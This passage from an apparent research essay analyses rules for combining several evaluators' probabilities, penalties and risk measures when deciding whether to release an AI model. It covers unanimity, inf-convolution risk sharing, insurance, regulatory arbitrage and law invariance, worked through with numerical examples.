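A shared model may not be enough when evaluators attach penalties to models. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that full unanimity forces the decision maker to ignore someone unless all the evaluators find the same model most plausible. This is because the decision maker must give some model a penalty of zero, and the decision maker's penalty for a model must be at least as high as each evaluator's weighted penalty. If one regulator's most plausible probability is 0.50 and the other's is 0.51, one of them gets no weight, however small the penalties are. It's hard to believe that a difference of 0.01 justifies ignoring a regulator, so this seems a better argument against full unanimity than against combining their views.

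Mudekereza's planner fears that all the individuals' models are wrong. The planner may use any set of priors made up of mixtures of those models and chooses the set that makes welfare highest, which is always a single individual's model. In the three-state example with shared losses, this rule would favor A's model, which gives the lowest entropic score. A safety regulator has little reason to choose whichever probabilities make a release look best. But requiring the planner to consider every mixture doesn't produce a compromise either, because the worst case is then C's score, as under the strictest-evaluator rule.

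Mudekereza shows that aggregation is possible again under stronger assumptions. The individuals must have different values and share at least one model, and each must consider all the models within a certain distance of a central one. The planner can then adopt a weighted average of the central models, giving more weight to individuals who consider a smaller set of models. Evaluators would therefore get more weight for being confident, even if their confidence is unjustified.

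#### When evaluators withhold judgment

An evaluator might be unable to conclude that releasing a model is at least as good as withholding it, but also not think that releasing it is worse. Kurata and Nakamura ask what the decision maker should do when every evaluator is in this position. A natural answer is that the decision maker should not conclude that release is at least as good either.

This condition also fails when values differ. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the probability of a state between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform gives Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and gives Bob −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good, because each thinks the reform might pay off. The condition then prevents the decision maker from concluding it either, although the reform's payoffs add up to −40 in both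 states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, under this condition, the decision maker can count the values of more than one person only if those people share a single probability model.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply the condition only where the evaluators' values agree. For every choice of one probability model from each evaluator's set, the decision maker's set must then contain some weighted average of the chosen models. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 30 from a reform in the good state and −70 otherwise, so the reform is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Danan and colleagues' restricted condition would let the decision maker use 0.8 alone and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's condition requires the set to include a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, so the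 decision maker can't conclude that the reform is worthwhile. For an AI model release, this would prevent a decision maker from keeping only the most optimistic probabilities.

### Asking for probabilities and harms separately

Final scores hide disagreements like the one between A and C. A better method is to give the evaluators a common list of outcomes and ask how likely each one is and how bad it would be. The decision maker can then weight an evaluator's two answers differently. A biosecurity laboratory may know a lot about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but this gives it no special authority on how to weigh deaths against lost medical research. A legislature or a regulator with a public mandate has a better claim to decide that.

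Separate answers also allow a check that Kurata and Nakamura adapt from work by Billot and Qu. The decision maker counts an agreement only if every evaluator would still accept after adopting any other evaluator's probabilities. A and C fail this check because A would reject the release under C's probabilities. They would pass if A put the catastrophe's net loss at 290 or less, so evaluators can pass despite small differences in values.

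The main objection is that evaluators' probabilities are hard to separate from their values. A catastrophe adds 8 to an evaluator's expected loss whether the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.001 and a net loss of 8,000 or a probability of 0.008 and a net loss of 1,000. Gajdos and colleagues point out that if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, a person's choices no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. The decision maker therefore can't infer an evaluator's probabilities and values from past verdicts and has to ask for them. Even then, an evaluator who dreads a catastrophe may report a higher probability to be on the safe side.

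An evaluator subtracts penalties from expected net loss, so penalties are in units of harm, and Nakamura notes that they are unique only once we fix a scale for utility. A reported penalty of 12 for some model therefore depends on the evaluator's utility scale as well as their beliefs. Sets of priors don't have this problem, which is a practical reason to ask evaluators for ranges of probabilities instead.

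Values can also enter through the terms an expert uses. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) argues that some of the basic concepts and assumptions of economics contain values that economists often fail to acknowledge. "Catastrophe" and "contained incident" have the same problem, since two evaluators may disagree about which events belong in each category. Defining the outcomes by numbers of deaths, financial damage or days of lost service would make the probabilities easier to compare. Someone would still have to choose which harms to include, and the decision would ignore any that were left out.

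## Sharing or transferring the risk: the inf-convolution

So far, every evaluator has judged the whole release. If the evaluators will also bear its costs, as a developer and its insurers do, they can divide the net loss among themselves, and each then judges only its own share. The inf-convolution is the lowest total risk they can reach in this way. For two parties with risk measures ρ_A and ρ_B, it is

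(ρ_A □ ρ_B)(X) = inf { ρ_A(X_A) + ρ_B(X_B) : X_A + X_B = X }.

The shares X_A and X_B can depend on how things turn out, but they must add up to X in every state. "Inf" is short for infimum, the lowest value that the total reaches or approaches.

A fixed payment from one party to the other raises the payer's score by as much as it lowers the recipient's, because both measures are translation-invariant. The total stays the same, so if it is zero or less, some payment makes both shares acceptable.

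Suppose a release has a net loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe and −10 otherwise, and that A and B now each have a set of priors. A allows any probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.005, and B any from 0.003 to 0.01. B's worst-case expected loss is −10 + 1,010 × 0.01 = 0.1, so B alone rejects the release.

If B is the developer and A is an insurer, A can agree to pay B 1,010 after a catastrophe, which leaves B with a gain of 10 in both states. B's share then scores −10 and A's scores 1,010 × 0.005 = 5.05, for a total of −4.95. If B pays A a premium of 7, B's score becomes −3 and A's becomes −1.95, so both accept.

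### Penalties add

The dual representation shows why no other division does better. The penalty α(Q) is the highest expected net loss under Q among the releases that a party accepts. Together, A and B accept any release that they can split into one share acceptable to A and another acceptable to B. The highest expected net loss among such releases is the sum of the two separate maxima, because A and B can choose their shares independently:

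α(Q) = α_A(Q) + α_B(Q).

*Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures* (Barrieu and El Karoui, 2007) proves this for convex risk measures in general, as long as the inf-convolution is finite at zero.

For coherent measures, the sum is zero only for models that both parties consider possible. A and B both consider probabilities from 0.003 to 0.005 possible, and the worst of these gives −10 + 1,010 × 0.005 = −4.95. Models that only B considers possible no longer count, because B can transfer to A the losses that matter under them. The strictest-evaluator rule instead keeps every model that either party considers possible.

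Adding a party cannot raise the total risk, since the others can leave the newcomer with nothing. Barrieu and El Karoui show that adding a party who judges every share by its worst possible outcome leaves the total unchanged. That party would alone determine the result under the strictest-evaluator rule.

With two states and overlapping ranges of probability, sharing gives the lower of the two scores, the same as the most-lenient-evaluator rule. With three states it can go lower still. Suppose Insurer 1 allows a contained incident any probability up to 0.2 and a catastrophe any up to 0.005, while Insurer 2 allows up to 0.05 and 0.02. For the three-state release, their scores are 5.05 and 12.7, so both reject it. But they could divide it like this:

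| State | Net loss | Insurer 1's share | Insurer 2's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All goes well | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Contained misuse incident | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| Catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Worst expected net loss | | −4.95 | 2.5 |

The total is −2.45. If Insurer 1 pays Insurer 2 a fixed 3, both accept their shares.

This makes sense for insurers, who have each taken on the danger that worries them less. But it violates unanimity when used to combine opinions about one release, because the combined judgment accepts what both parties reject. Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, point out that the inf-convolution does not suit applying several risk measures to the same position, because the position is then fixed.

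### When the parties have no model in common

A and C in the running example each have a single probability model. A gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.001, and C gives it 0.02. Suppose A promises to pay C 1,000 after a catastrophe, in return for a fixed payment of 10. A expects to pay out 1 and so gain 9, while C expects to receive 20 and so gain 10. The bet lowers their total expected net loss by 19, and a bet a thousand times as large lowers it by 19,000.

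The total therefore has no lower limit for any release. A and C would "accept" a release certain to cause a catastrophe if they could bet enough on something else they disagreed about. Like the two duelists, they both want the bet only because their beliefs conflict.

Barrieu and El Karoui prove that the inf-convolution is finite exactly when at least one model has a finite penalty for both parties. A tiny difference can change the result. If A allows probabilities up to 0.005 and C allows 0.005 and above, they share one model and the total is finite, but if C's range starts at 0.0051, they share none and the total is not finite. *Risk sharing with Lambda Value-at-Risk under heterogeneous beliefs* (Liu, Tsanakas and Wei, 2024) shows that the total has no lower limit when each party is certain of an event that the other rules out. This holds for any two monotone and translation-invariant measures,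 each law-invariant under its own party's beliefs.

The formula does not limit the bets, and adding a limit removes the problem. If A and C can divide each gain or loss but cannot bet beyond it, the lowest total for the three-state release is −8.04, which is A's own score. Insurance contracts usually have such a limit, because they cover a loss and do not let the insured profit from it.

### The entropic case and the geometric pool

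Parties who use the entropic measure always have models in common if they agree on which states are possible. Each party's penalty is the relative entropy of Q with respect to its own model, divided by γ. If A and C have the same γ, the penalties add up to

(1/γ) Σ Q(s) log [ Q(s)² / (P_A(s)P_C(s)) ] = (2/γ) Σ Q(s) log [ Q(s) / √(P_A(s)P_C(s)) ],

where the sums run over the states s. The square roots are geometric averages of the two probabilities. They add up to a number Z that is less than 1 unless the two models are identical. Dividing them by Z gives a new probability model G, the geometric pool, and the combined penalty becomes

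(2/γ) [ relative entropy of Q with respect to G − log Z ].

The inf-convolution is therefore the entropic score under G, with γ halved, plus the constant (2/γ) log Z. If the parties differ in caution, the pool weights each party's probabilities in proportion to that party's 1/γ, so the less cautious party's probabilities count for more.

The table compares the two pools for A and C with equal weights.

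| | A | C | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All goes well | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.956 |
| Contained misuse incident | 0.019 | 0.08 | 0.0495 | 0.0397 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0105 | 0.00455 |
| Expected net loss | −8.04 | 14.2 | 3.08 | −3.42 |

A decision maker who decides by expected net loss would reject the release under the linear pool and accept it under the geometric pool. Pooling all three evaluators' judgments leads to the same two decisions. The geometric pool then puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.0047 and the release's expected net loss at −3.19, compared with an expected net loss of 1.15 under the linear pool.

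For a rare catastrophe, the geometric pool is much more sensitive to the lowest estimate than the linear pool is. If A lowered its probability of catastrophe to one in a million, the linear pool of A and C would still give about 0.01, but the geometric pool would give about 0.00014. If A lowered it to zero, the geometric pool would also give zero, whatever C's estimate. A single overconfident evaluator could therefore remove the catastrophe from the calculation. That is a serious drawback in a safety decision, even though the geometric pool has an advantage when new evidence arrives.

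#### What the constant means

With γ = 0.001, the constant for A and C is −35.1. The entropic score under G, with γ halved, is −2.03, so the inf-convolution is −37.1. But withholding the model scores −35.1, because A and C can bet on incidents and catastrophes in general even if the developer releases nothing. Only the difference, −2.03, comes from the release and matters for the decision.

Betting plays a large part in the best division. A and C each take half of the release. C also pays A about 43 if all goes well, and A pays C about 719 after a contained incident and 1,498 after a catastrophe.

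| State | Net loss | A's share | C's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All goes well | −10 | −47.6 | 37.6 |
| Contained misuse incident | 40 | 739 | −699 |
| Catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,998 | −998 |

C thinks a catastrophe is far more likely than A does, and gets a contract that pays 998 if one happens. Each party's score is −18.6, so both are satisfied. C's acceptance doesn't mean that C now thinks the release is safe.

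Righi and Moresco also study a version in which the parties' penalties are averaged with fixed weights rather than added. With equal weights for A and C, γ stays at 0.001 and the score under G is −0.07, compared with 10.7 under the linear pool. This version separates the effect of pooling from the extra risk tolerance the parties gain by sharing, and pooling alone is barely enough for acceptance.

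#### Markets as pools

Markets also average traders' beliefs, and the kind of average depends on the traders' attitudes to risk. *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2026) recalls that a market of traders with logarithmic utility behaves like one trader whose belief is a weighted arithmetic average of theirs. With exponential utility, which corresponds to the entropic measure, the average is geometric, as Robert Wilson showed in 1968.

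Norman's own result covers more general utilities. Assuming that the total amount to be shared is the same in every state, he shows that one trader who has several priors and judges by the worst of them can reproduce the market's prices and trading volumes, even though each actual trader has a single prior. Disagreement between confident traders can therefore look like caution in the market as a whole. The result concerns equilibrium prices, so it does not establish whether a best division exists for the parties in an inf-convolution.

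### Whether a best division exists

Sharing is simplest when the parties agree on the probabilities. Barrieu and El Karoui (2005), in *Inf-convolution of risk measures and optimal risk transfer*, start from a 1962 theorem by Karl Borch. If two parties have exponential utility and the same probabilities, the best division gives each a fixed share of the loss, proportional to its risk tolerance, 1/γ. The pair then acts like one party whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs.

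Under B's entropic measure, the three-state release has a risk of 0.97 and is rejected. If two parties both use this measure and take half each, their total risk is −1.17 and they can accept the release together. Barrieu and El Karoui's later work extends proportional sharing to any two parties whose convex measures differ only in risk tolerance. The proportions stay the same if both parties can also reduce their risk by trading in the same financial market under the same conditions.

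Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2008) proved a more general result, which *Systemic Optimal Risk Transfer Equilibrium* (2019) recounts. A best division exists when the parties' measures are convex, translation-invariant and law-invariant under one shared reference measure. It can be chosen to be comonotone, meaning that no party's share falls when the total loss rises. Liebrich (2021) explains the usual proof in *Risk Sharing Under Heterogeneous Beliefs Without Convexity*. Any division can be replaced by a comonotone one that is at least as good for everyone, so we need to search only comonotone divisions. Fixed payments between the parties then keep the shares within bounds, and a sequence of better and better divisions has a limit that is itself a division.

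#### Different reference measures

The proof fails when the parties have different reference measures, and a best division may not exist. *Optimal Risk Sharing with Different Reference Probabilities* (Acciaio and Svindland, 2009) gives a simple reason. If party A assigns zero probability to a state and party B does not, A will accept any loss in that state without compensation, and B will always want to transfer more.

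This can happen even when the total has a lower limit. Suppose A uses expected net loss and is certain no catastrophe will occur, while B uses the entropic measure with γ = 0.001 and assigns a catastrophe a probability of 0.005. Even with no release, A can promise to pay B after a catastrophe. As the payment grows, B's score approaches −5.01 but never reaches it, so no promise is best.

Acciaio and Svindland prove that a best division exists under certain conditions. The parties must agree on a finite list of scenarios, and each must give every scenario a positive probability. One party must give the other's reference measure a finite penalty. The parties must also be unable to lower their total risk by trading when there is nothing to share, although a more technical condition can replace this one. They can disagree about the probabilities, which suits competitors who keep their internal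 models secret. For an AI release, the list of scenarios would have to define an incident precisely enough for a contract to depend on it.

Liebrich does not need convexity or a finite list of possible losses, but the parties must be able to split the future into a finite number of cases and agree on the probabilities within each one. They may disagree about how likely the cases are. Two insurers could disagree about the chance of a major cyberattack, for example, but agree on how the damage would be distributed if one happened. Under some further conditions, a best division of the risk exists, though it is usually not comonotone and the combined measure generally loses law invariance. In the entropic example, the division in which C profits from a catastrophe is best but not comonotone.

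Value-at-Risk leads to a different pattern. According to Liu and colleagues, Embrechts and colleagues (2020) found that when parties with different beliefs use Value-at-Risk or Expected Shortfall, the best divisions are countermonotonic, meaning that one party's share never rises along with another's. Liu and colleagues derive a similar form for a generalization of Value-at-Risk. Each party takes a fixed amount, and the parties divide up the states in which the loss is larger. Each then bears the whole excess loss in its own group of states, which it considers unlikely enough to ignore, so the division lowers the risk scores without making anyone safer.

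### Insurance and liability

The inf-convolution describes insurance well. In Barrieu and El Karoui's version, one party designs a contract to reduce its own risk, and the other accepts if the contract does not increase its risk. Their version is meant for risks that nobody trades on a market, such as extreme weather, natural catastrophes and terrorist attacks. A developer's liability for an AI incident could be another such risk. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, would have the same effect as insurance.

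Unlike the optimist under the most-lenient-evaluator rule, an optimistic insurer has to pay if the release goes wrong, so it has a reason to investigate. The insurer can still be wrong, and a developer looking for the lowest premium will tend to find the insurer who most underestimates the danger.

The insurer also has to be able to pay. Liebrich places no limit on how large a share may be, which is standard in this theory, and A's share of 1,998 may be more than A owns. Limited assets matter for liability too. Suppose that a developer with B's probabilities is liable for all harm but can pay only 300. Its own expected net loss is then

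0.95 × (−10) + 0.045 × 40 + 0.005 × 300 = −6.2,

while the public bears the other 700 in a catastrophe, at an expected cost of 3.5. The developer accepts the release with more confidence than the full expected net loss of −2.7 would justify. If C's probabilities are correct, the developer's expected net loss is only 0.2, and the public's is 14.

Another problem is that the developer can affect the risk. Barrieu and El Karoui mention moral hazard, the problem that insured people may take less care, but they leave it out of their model. In the two-state example, the insured developer keeps its gain of 10 whether or not there is a catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on safeguards. An insurer could require particular safeguards or leave part of the loss with the developer. If the developer kept part of the loss, the division would no longer have the lowest total score,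 but the actual probability of catastrophe might fall.

### Harm that nobody can transfer

Dividing X into shares that add up to X misrepresents a catastrophe that kills people or disables services everyone relies on, because several parties may each suffer the whole of X. A contract can move money between the survivors but not the harm itself, and the people at risk may not have signed it.

Suppose A, B and C represent three countries that would each bear the full net loss in the three-state example and can make only fixed payments to each other before the release. Their total risk is the sum of their scores for the whole release, 3.46, so no payments can satisfy all three. They reject the release, as they would under the equal-weight average. If the countries can't compensate each other at all and each must consent, the result is the strictest-evaluator rule.

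How the parties bear a loss therefore affects which rule makes sense. They may reasonably use the inf-convolution to share the financial cost of a contained incident, even if they should not use it for a catastrophe. A decision maker could let insurers price the transferable losses and ask every evaluator to judge the harm that remains. But an evaluator's score for a release is not generally the sum of its scores for the parts, so someone would still need to assess the whole release.

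### Splitting a release among regulators

The same formula describes someone looking for the easiest way past several regulators. Castagnoli and colleagues give the example of clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and require each trader to deposit a margin against possible losses. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, American and European law required traders to use clearing houses for many derivatives. A clearing house may raise its margin more than proportionally as a position grows, since a large position is harder to sell in an emergency. A dealer can then deposit less margin by dividing the position among several clearing houses, and the lowest possible total is the inf-convolution of their risk measures.

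A dealer may be able to use only certain combinations of clearing houses. It then finds the lowest total for each permitted combination and picks the lowest of those. If it can use only one clearing house at a time, the result is the lowest individual score. A developer choosing one country in which to launch a model is in the same position.

Regulatory arbitrage can occur even when every regulator uses the same measure. Righi and Moresco describe work by Ruodu Wang (2016) on cases where dividing a position reduces the capital a regulator requires. Two regulators who both use B's entropic measure would each accept half of the three-state release, just as the two risk-sharing parties did. As the number of equal parts grows, the total approaches −2.7, B's expected net loss, and the margin that the entropic measure adds for caution shrinks toward zero.

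Value-at-Risk is even easier to exploit. Suppose two regulators both use it at the 5% level, and both assign a 4% probability to a contained incident and 4% to a catastrophe. The whole release scores 40. If the developer assigns the catastrophe to one regulator and the incident to the other, in the same shares as in the insurers' table, each regulator's score ignores the danger assigned to it because 4% is below the 5% level, and the scores are −10 and 0.

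A single coherent measure prevents this, because the scores of the parts can never add up to less than the score of the whole. When the parts are scored by different coherent measures, they can add up to less, as the two insurers showed. If the insurers were regulators, the developer could split up a release that each would reject as a whole and get it past both of them. The developer would send each danger to the regulator that found it less alarming, even though the regulator that knew most about it might be the safer choice.

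Differences between regulators can also have benefits. Barrieu and El Karoui argue that a regulator who wants more diversification should impose very different rules on different firms, which they see as support for letting reinsurers operate in financial markets. Acciaio and Svindland give the example of firms whose supervisors test them against different crises. These firms may exchange risks to pass, which could count as either sharing or arbitrage. If each firm can really absorb the losses it takes on, the exchange makes them safer, and the better test results are deserved.

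A model release usually fails that condition when it is split up only for review. A developer might submit the cyber capabilities to one body and the biological capabilities to another, but an attacker would have access to both. The public, rather than the bodies that approved the parts, would bear the total harm. Separate reviews can still make good use of specialists, as long as someone then judges the complete model and can reject it even if every part has passed.

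## Law invariance and the conflict between reference measures

Expected Shortfall, Value-at-Risk and the entropic measure are law-invariant, which means that ρ(X) = ρ(Y) whenever X and Y have the same distribution of losses under P. Here P is the evaluator's probability model, or "reference measure." Decision theorists call nearly the same property probabilistic sophistication.

Much of the appeal of law invariance is practical. Liebrich and Munari (2022), in *Law-Invariant Functionals that Collapse to the Mean*, point out that it lets people estimate a score statistically. An evaluator with good records of how often incidents of each size occur can use them directly. Law invariance also seems fair, because two developers whose releases have the same chance of every loss get the same score. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, show that for a monotone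 measure, law invariance amounts to the natural consistency condition that X must score at least as high as Y whenever X is at least as likely as Y to exceed each level of loss.

### Mixtures of Expected Shortfalls

Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent measure, under technical conditions, has the form

ρ(X) = max over mixtures w of { w₁ES₁(X) + w₂ES₂(X) + … },

where ES₁, ES₂ and so on are Expected Shortfalls at different levels. A mixture gives each level a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. (They can also be spread over a continuous range of levels.) At the 100% level, Expected Shortfall is the expected net loss, and as the level falls toward zero it approaches the worst possible loss.

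Suppose B considers two mixtures. One puts 90% of the weight on expected net loss and 10% on Expected Shortfall at the 25% level, which gives 0.9 × (−2.7) + 0.1 × 19.2 = −0.51. The other puts 98% on expected net loss and 2% on Expected Shortfall at the 5% level, which gives 0.07. B's score is the higher of the two, 0.07, so B narrowly rejects the release.

An evaluator who wants a law-invariant coherent measure therefore only has to decide how much weight to give the worst 1%, 5% or 25% of outcomes. For convex measures, each choice of weights also has a penalty.

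### What the distribution leaves out

A law-invariant score does not depend on which state causes the loss. Wang and Ziegel (2018) object in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* that a financial regulator cares more about a bank that would lose heavily in a crisis than about one that would lose as much in ordinary times. They add that a lottery ticket and an insurance contract may have the same distribution of gains and losses but very different effects on the person who buys them.

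For AI models, the missing information includes whether several of them would fail together. Suppose a model already in use has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and two new models each have the same chance of causing the same loss. The first new model would fail in exactly the same circumstances as the existing model, and the second only in other circumstances. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.001, each new model scores 17.0 on its own. The combined loss from the existing model and a new one scores 61.9 with the first new model and 33.8 with the second.

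An evaluator can avoid this mistake by scoring the total instead of the new release alone, and the measure can stay law-invariant. But the evaluator then has to know how other developers' models might fail, which those developers may not disclose.

### When two evaluators each want law invariance

Suppose evaluators A and C each ask the decision maker to give two releases the same combined score whenever the releases have the same distribution of losses under that evaluator's probabilities. Liebrich (2024) shows in *Are reference measures of law-invariant functionals unique?* that a decision maker who grants both requests can make almost no use of anyone's probabilities.

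Liebrich's theorem concerns a rule that scores every bounded loss and is law-invariant under two different atomless reference measures, P and Q. If some event has zero probability under one measure but not the other, the rule gives every loss, and so every release, the same score. If P and Q have the same zero-probability events and the rule is monotone, the score depends only on the best and worst possible loss. For losses that can take infinitely many values, the theorem also requires a mild continuity condition, which any monotone and translation-invariant rule meets.

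A measure is atomless if every event with positive probability can be split into two events of positive probability. We can then split off any fraction of an event's probability. A measure on a finite list of states can't be atomless, but it can be if each state's description also includes a continuous quantity, such as the reading of a random-number generator.

#### A chain of equal scores

Suppose A and C agree that the generator is equally likely to show any number between 0 and 1, whatever happens with the release. The table describes five imaginary releases, each with a net loss of 1,000 in the event shown and −10 otherwise.

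| Event that causes the loss | A's probability | C's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Reading below 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Contained incident or catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Reading below 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first and second releases have the same loss distribution under A, so they must get the same score. The same is true of the second and third under C, the third and fourth under A, and the fourth and fifth under C. All five must therefore get the same score, even though A and C agree that the fifth is 100 times as likely as the first to cause the loss.

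We can continue the chain by adding part of the good state to the event. Each further round reduces the agreed chance of avoiding the loss by about 8%, so after 53 rounds the loss is more than 99% likely, but the score still hasn't changed.

#### The general proof

The proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Each event E corresponds to a point with coordinates P(E) and Q(E). When P and Q are atomless, the theorem implies that these points form a convex region. The region includes the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. If P and Q differ, some event lies off the diagonal, and its complement lies on the other side. By convexity, the region then extends to both sides of every point on the diagonal except its two ends, so another step like those in the table is always possible. Liebrich shows that such steps connect any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

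He then repeats the argument for one size of loss at a time. For a release with finitely many possible losses, the score depends only on which losses are possible, not on how likely they are. Monotonicity then implies that only the best and worst losses matter. If we lower all the intermediate losses to the best, or raise them all to the worst, we get two releases with the same two possible losses and therefore the same score. The original release lies between them, so it has that score too.

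If A thinks a catastrophe is impossible and C doesn't, the rule can't even use the worst loss. A's request means that changing the loss in a catastrophe never changes the score. C's request extends this to any event that C considers as likely as the catastrophe. Liebrich divides up the states and moves the losses, one part at a time, into the event that A ignores, which shows that every release has the same score as withholding. No translation-invariant measure allows this, because a sure loss of 1 must score higher than a sure loss of zero.

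#### Only the worst loss counts

Liebrich also considers a stronger continuity condition, the Fatou property. If a bounded sequence of losses approaches X in every state, the score of X must be no higher than the lower limit of the scores in the sequence. Suppose we keep changing a release so that its best outcome becomes rarer and its worst outcome occurs the rest of the time. The score stays the same, but the release approaches a sure loss of the worst amount. That sure loss can't score higher than the original release, and by monotonicity it can't score lower. With translation invariance and normalization, the release's score is therefore its worst possible loss.

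Convexity has the same effect. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely events will happen, and each of 1,000 releases loses nothing in a different event and 1 in all the others. The releases have the same best and worst losses, so they have the same score. An equal mixture of them loses 0.999 whichever event happens, so by convexity that score must be at least 0.999. With more events and releases, the same argument brings this lower bound as close to 1 as we like.

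A convex risk measure that satisfies both A's and C's requests would therefore give the three-state release a score of 1,000. It would reject any release that could result in a net loss, making it far stricter than the strictest-evaluator rule.

#### Are the requests reasonable?

A's request would require the decision maker to ignore C whenever A sees no difference between two releases. A considers the two releases in the table equally risky, but C thinks a catastrophe is 20 times as likely as a reading below 0.001. Averaging A's and C's expected net losses with equal weights gives −8.99 for the first release and 0.61 for the second. A decision maker who gives C any weight should want to treat the two releases differently.

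The theorem is therefore a better argument against granting both requests than against combining judgments. Unanimity is a weaker requirement because it applies only when all the evaluators rank two releases the same way. The set-of-weights rule satisfies unanimity without being law-invariant under each evaluator's measure.

### Why the three-state example escapes

The theorem does not apply with only the three original states. A's probabilities are 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, so no two different events have the same probability. Two releases therefore have the same distribution for A only if they have the same net loss in every state. The same is true for B and C, so every rule is law-invariant under all three measures.

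Using a coarse description of the outcomes to avoid the theorem achieves little, because law invariance then no longer requires anything. Adding the random-number generator brings the conflict back without changing the danger. A decision maker who wants the verdict not to depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes should therefore not rely on a coarse description.

### Using several distributions together

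Wang and Ziegel propose a weaker condition. They call each probability model a scenario. A risk measure is scenario-based if it gives two releases the same score whenever they have the same distribution under every scenario in a given set. With A's and C's models as the scenarios, the five releases in the table can all have different scores, because no two have the same distribution under both models.

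Any rule that combines law-invariant scores, such as the average, the median or the set-of-weights rule, is scenario-based, but the class of scenario-based measures is much larger. One of Wang and Ziegel's measures is the Expected Shortfall of the highest of several losses, one drawn independently from each evaluator's distribution. For A, B and C at the 5% level, it equals 536.8, while the highest of their separate scores is 424. The measure is coherent but violates unanimity, because it ranks the release below a sure loss of 424 even though every evaluator considers the release at least as good as that loss.

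Wang and Ziegel also extend Kusuoka's result, showing that a scenario-based coherent measure is the maximum of mixtures of Expected Shortfalls taken under different scenarios as well as at different levels. Their proof requires each scenario to give probability 1 to its own set of states, with no overlap between the sets. This condition suits a comparison of "during a major cyberattack" with "in ordinary times," but not A, B and C, who all consider the same states possible.

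The international banking rules that take the worst of several stressed scenarios also account for unknown links between risks. As Wang and Ziegel describe them, banks calculate the worst-case Expected Shortfall twice, once using the estimated links between types of risk and once assuming that every type reaches its worst at the same time, and then average the results. An evaluator who doesn't know whether two AI models would fail together could take a similar average.

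Using several scenarios can also make scores more stable. For two small stock portfolios, Wang and Ziegel found that ordinary Expected Shortfall varied between 2% and 9% of the portfolio's value, and was too low just before the 2007 crisis. The highest Expected Shortfall over any 12-month period in the previous ten years stayed between 6% and 9%. But evaluators of a new kind of AI model would have to invent their scenarios.

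### Agreeing on some or all of the probabilities

The decision maker could instead adopt one reference measure, such as the linear pool, and require law invariance only under that measure. This allows any degree of caution and any of Kusuoka's mixtures, but the evaluators must accept that the combined score may differ between releases that look the same to one of them.

A single measure also hides disagreement. The equal pool of A and C gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.0105, so law invariance under the pool requires losing 1,000 in a catastrophe to score the same as losing 1,000 when the generator's reading is below 0.0105. The evaluators agree about the generator, but their estimates for the catastrophe differ by a factor of 20. A decision maker who wants to be more cautious about disputed probabilities can't be law-invariant under the pool.

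As a compromise, Shen and colleagues require law invariance only for losses that depend on events whose probabilities are not in doubt. They give the example of a firm with plenty of data on property insurance claims but little on a new stock. Even if the firm's model assigns the two the same distribution of losses, the firm has good reason to consider the stock riskier. For an AI developer, routine service outages might be like the insurance claims, and a first catastrophe like the stock.

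Many combining rules already satisfy this condition. Shen and colleagues prove that any scenario-based measure is law-invariant for losses that depend only on events independent of everything the models disagree about. For example, A and C agree on the distribution of any loss that depends only on the generator, and the higher of their expected net losses depends only on that distribution.

They warn that if evaluators don't know how the losses from two models are related, law invariance is reasonable for each model's losses separately but not for their total.

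### Does sharing preserve law invariance?

Suppose several parties share a loss, and each uses a law-invariant risk measure under the same reference measure. Liu, Wang and Wei (2020) show in *Is the inf-convolution of law-invariant preferences law-invariant?* that the lowest total risk the parties can reach need not depend only on the distribution of the total loss, even in an atomless model.

If the parties divide a loss so that each share depends only on the size of the total, they can divide any other loss with the same distribution in the same way. But they may also use extra randomness, such as a coin toss to decide who pays, and another loss with the same distribution might leave no independent randomness to use. Liu, Wang and Wei find, without assuming convexity, that law invariance does carry over if the model is rich enough and at least one party's measure is monotone or continuous.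 Filipović and Svindland had already proved that it carries over for convex, translation-invariant measures with the Fatou property, as *On Prudence of Risk Measures* (2026) notes.

These results assume a shared reference measure. Without one, the total usually loses law invariance. The entropic risk measure is an exception, because A's and C's total is law-invariant under the geometric pool of their reference measures. By Liebrich's theorem, if the model is atomless, the total can't be law-invariant under any other atomless measure, including A's or C's own.

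### The collapse to the mean

Law invariance can also conflict with fixing the score of an uncertain loss. Suppose a convex, law-invariant measure assigns a score of t/2 to a loss of t that occurs only if a fair coin lands heads, for every positive or negative t. Even if this gamble is unimportant, the evaluator must then score every release by its expected net loss, with no extra caution.

The dual representation shows why. If some model Q with a finite penalty gave heads a probability above one half, then for large enough t the expected loss minus the penalty would exceed t/2. If Q gave heads a probability below one half, the same would happen for large negative t. Every model the evaluator considers must therefore give heads exactly one half. By law invariance, the same holds for every other event that has probability one half under P. In an atomless model only P satisfies this, so the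 evaluator considers no other model.

Liebrich and Munari call results of this kind a "collapse to the mean" and extend them to some measures that aren't convex. In the convex case, the coin can be replaced by any uncertain loss to which the measure assigns risk in proportion to its amount.

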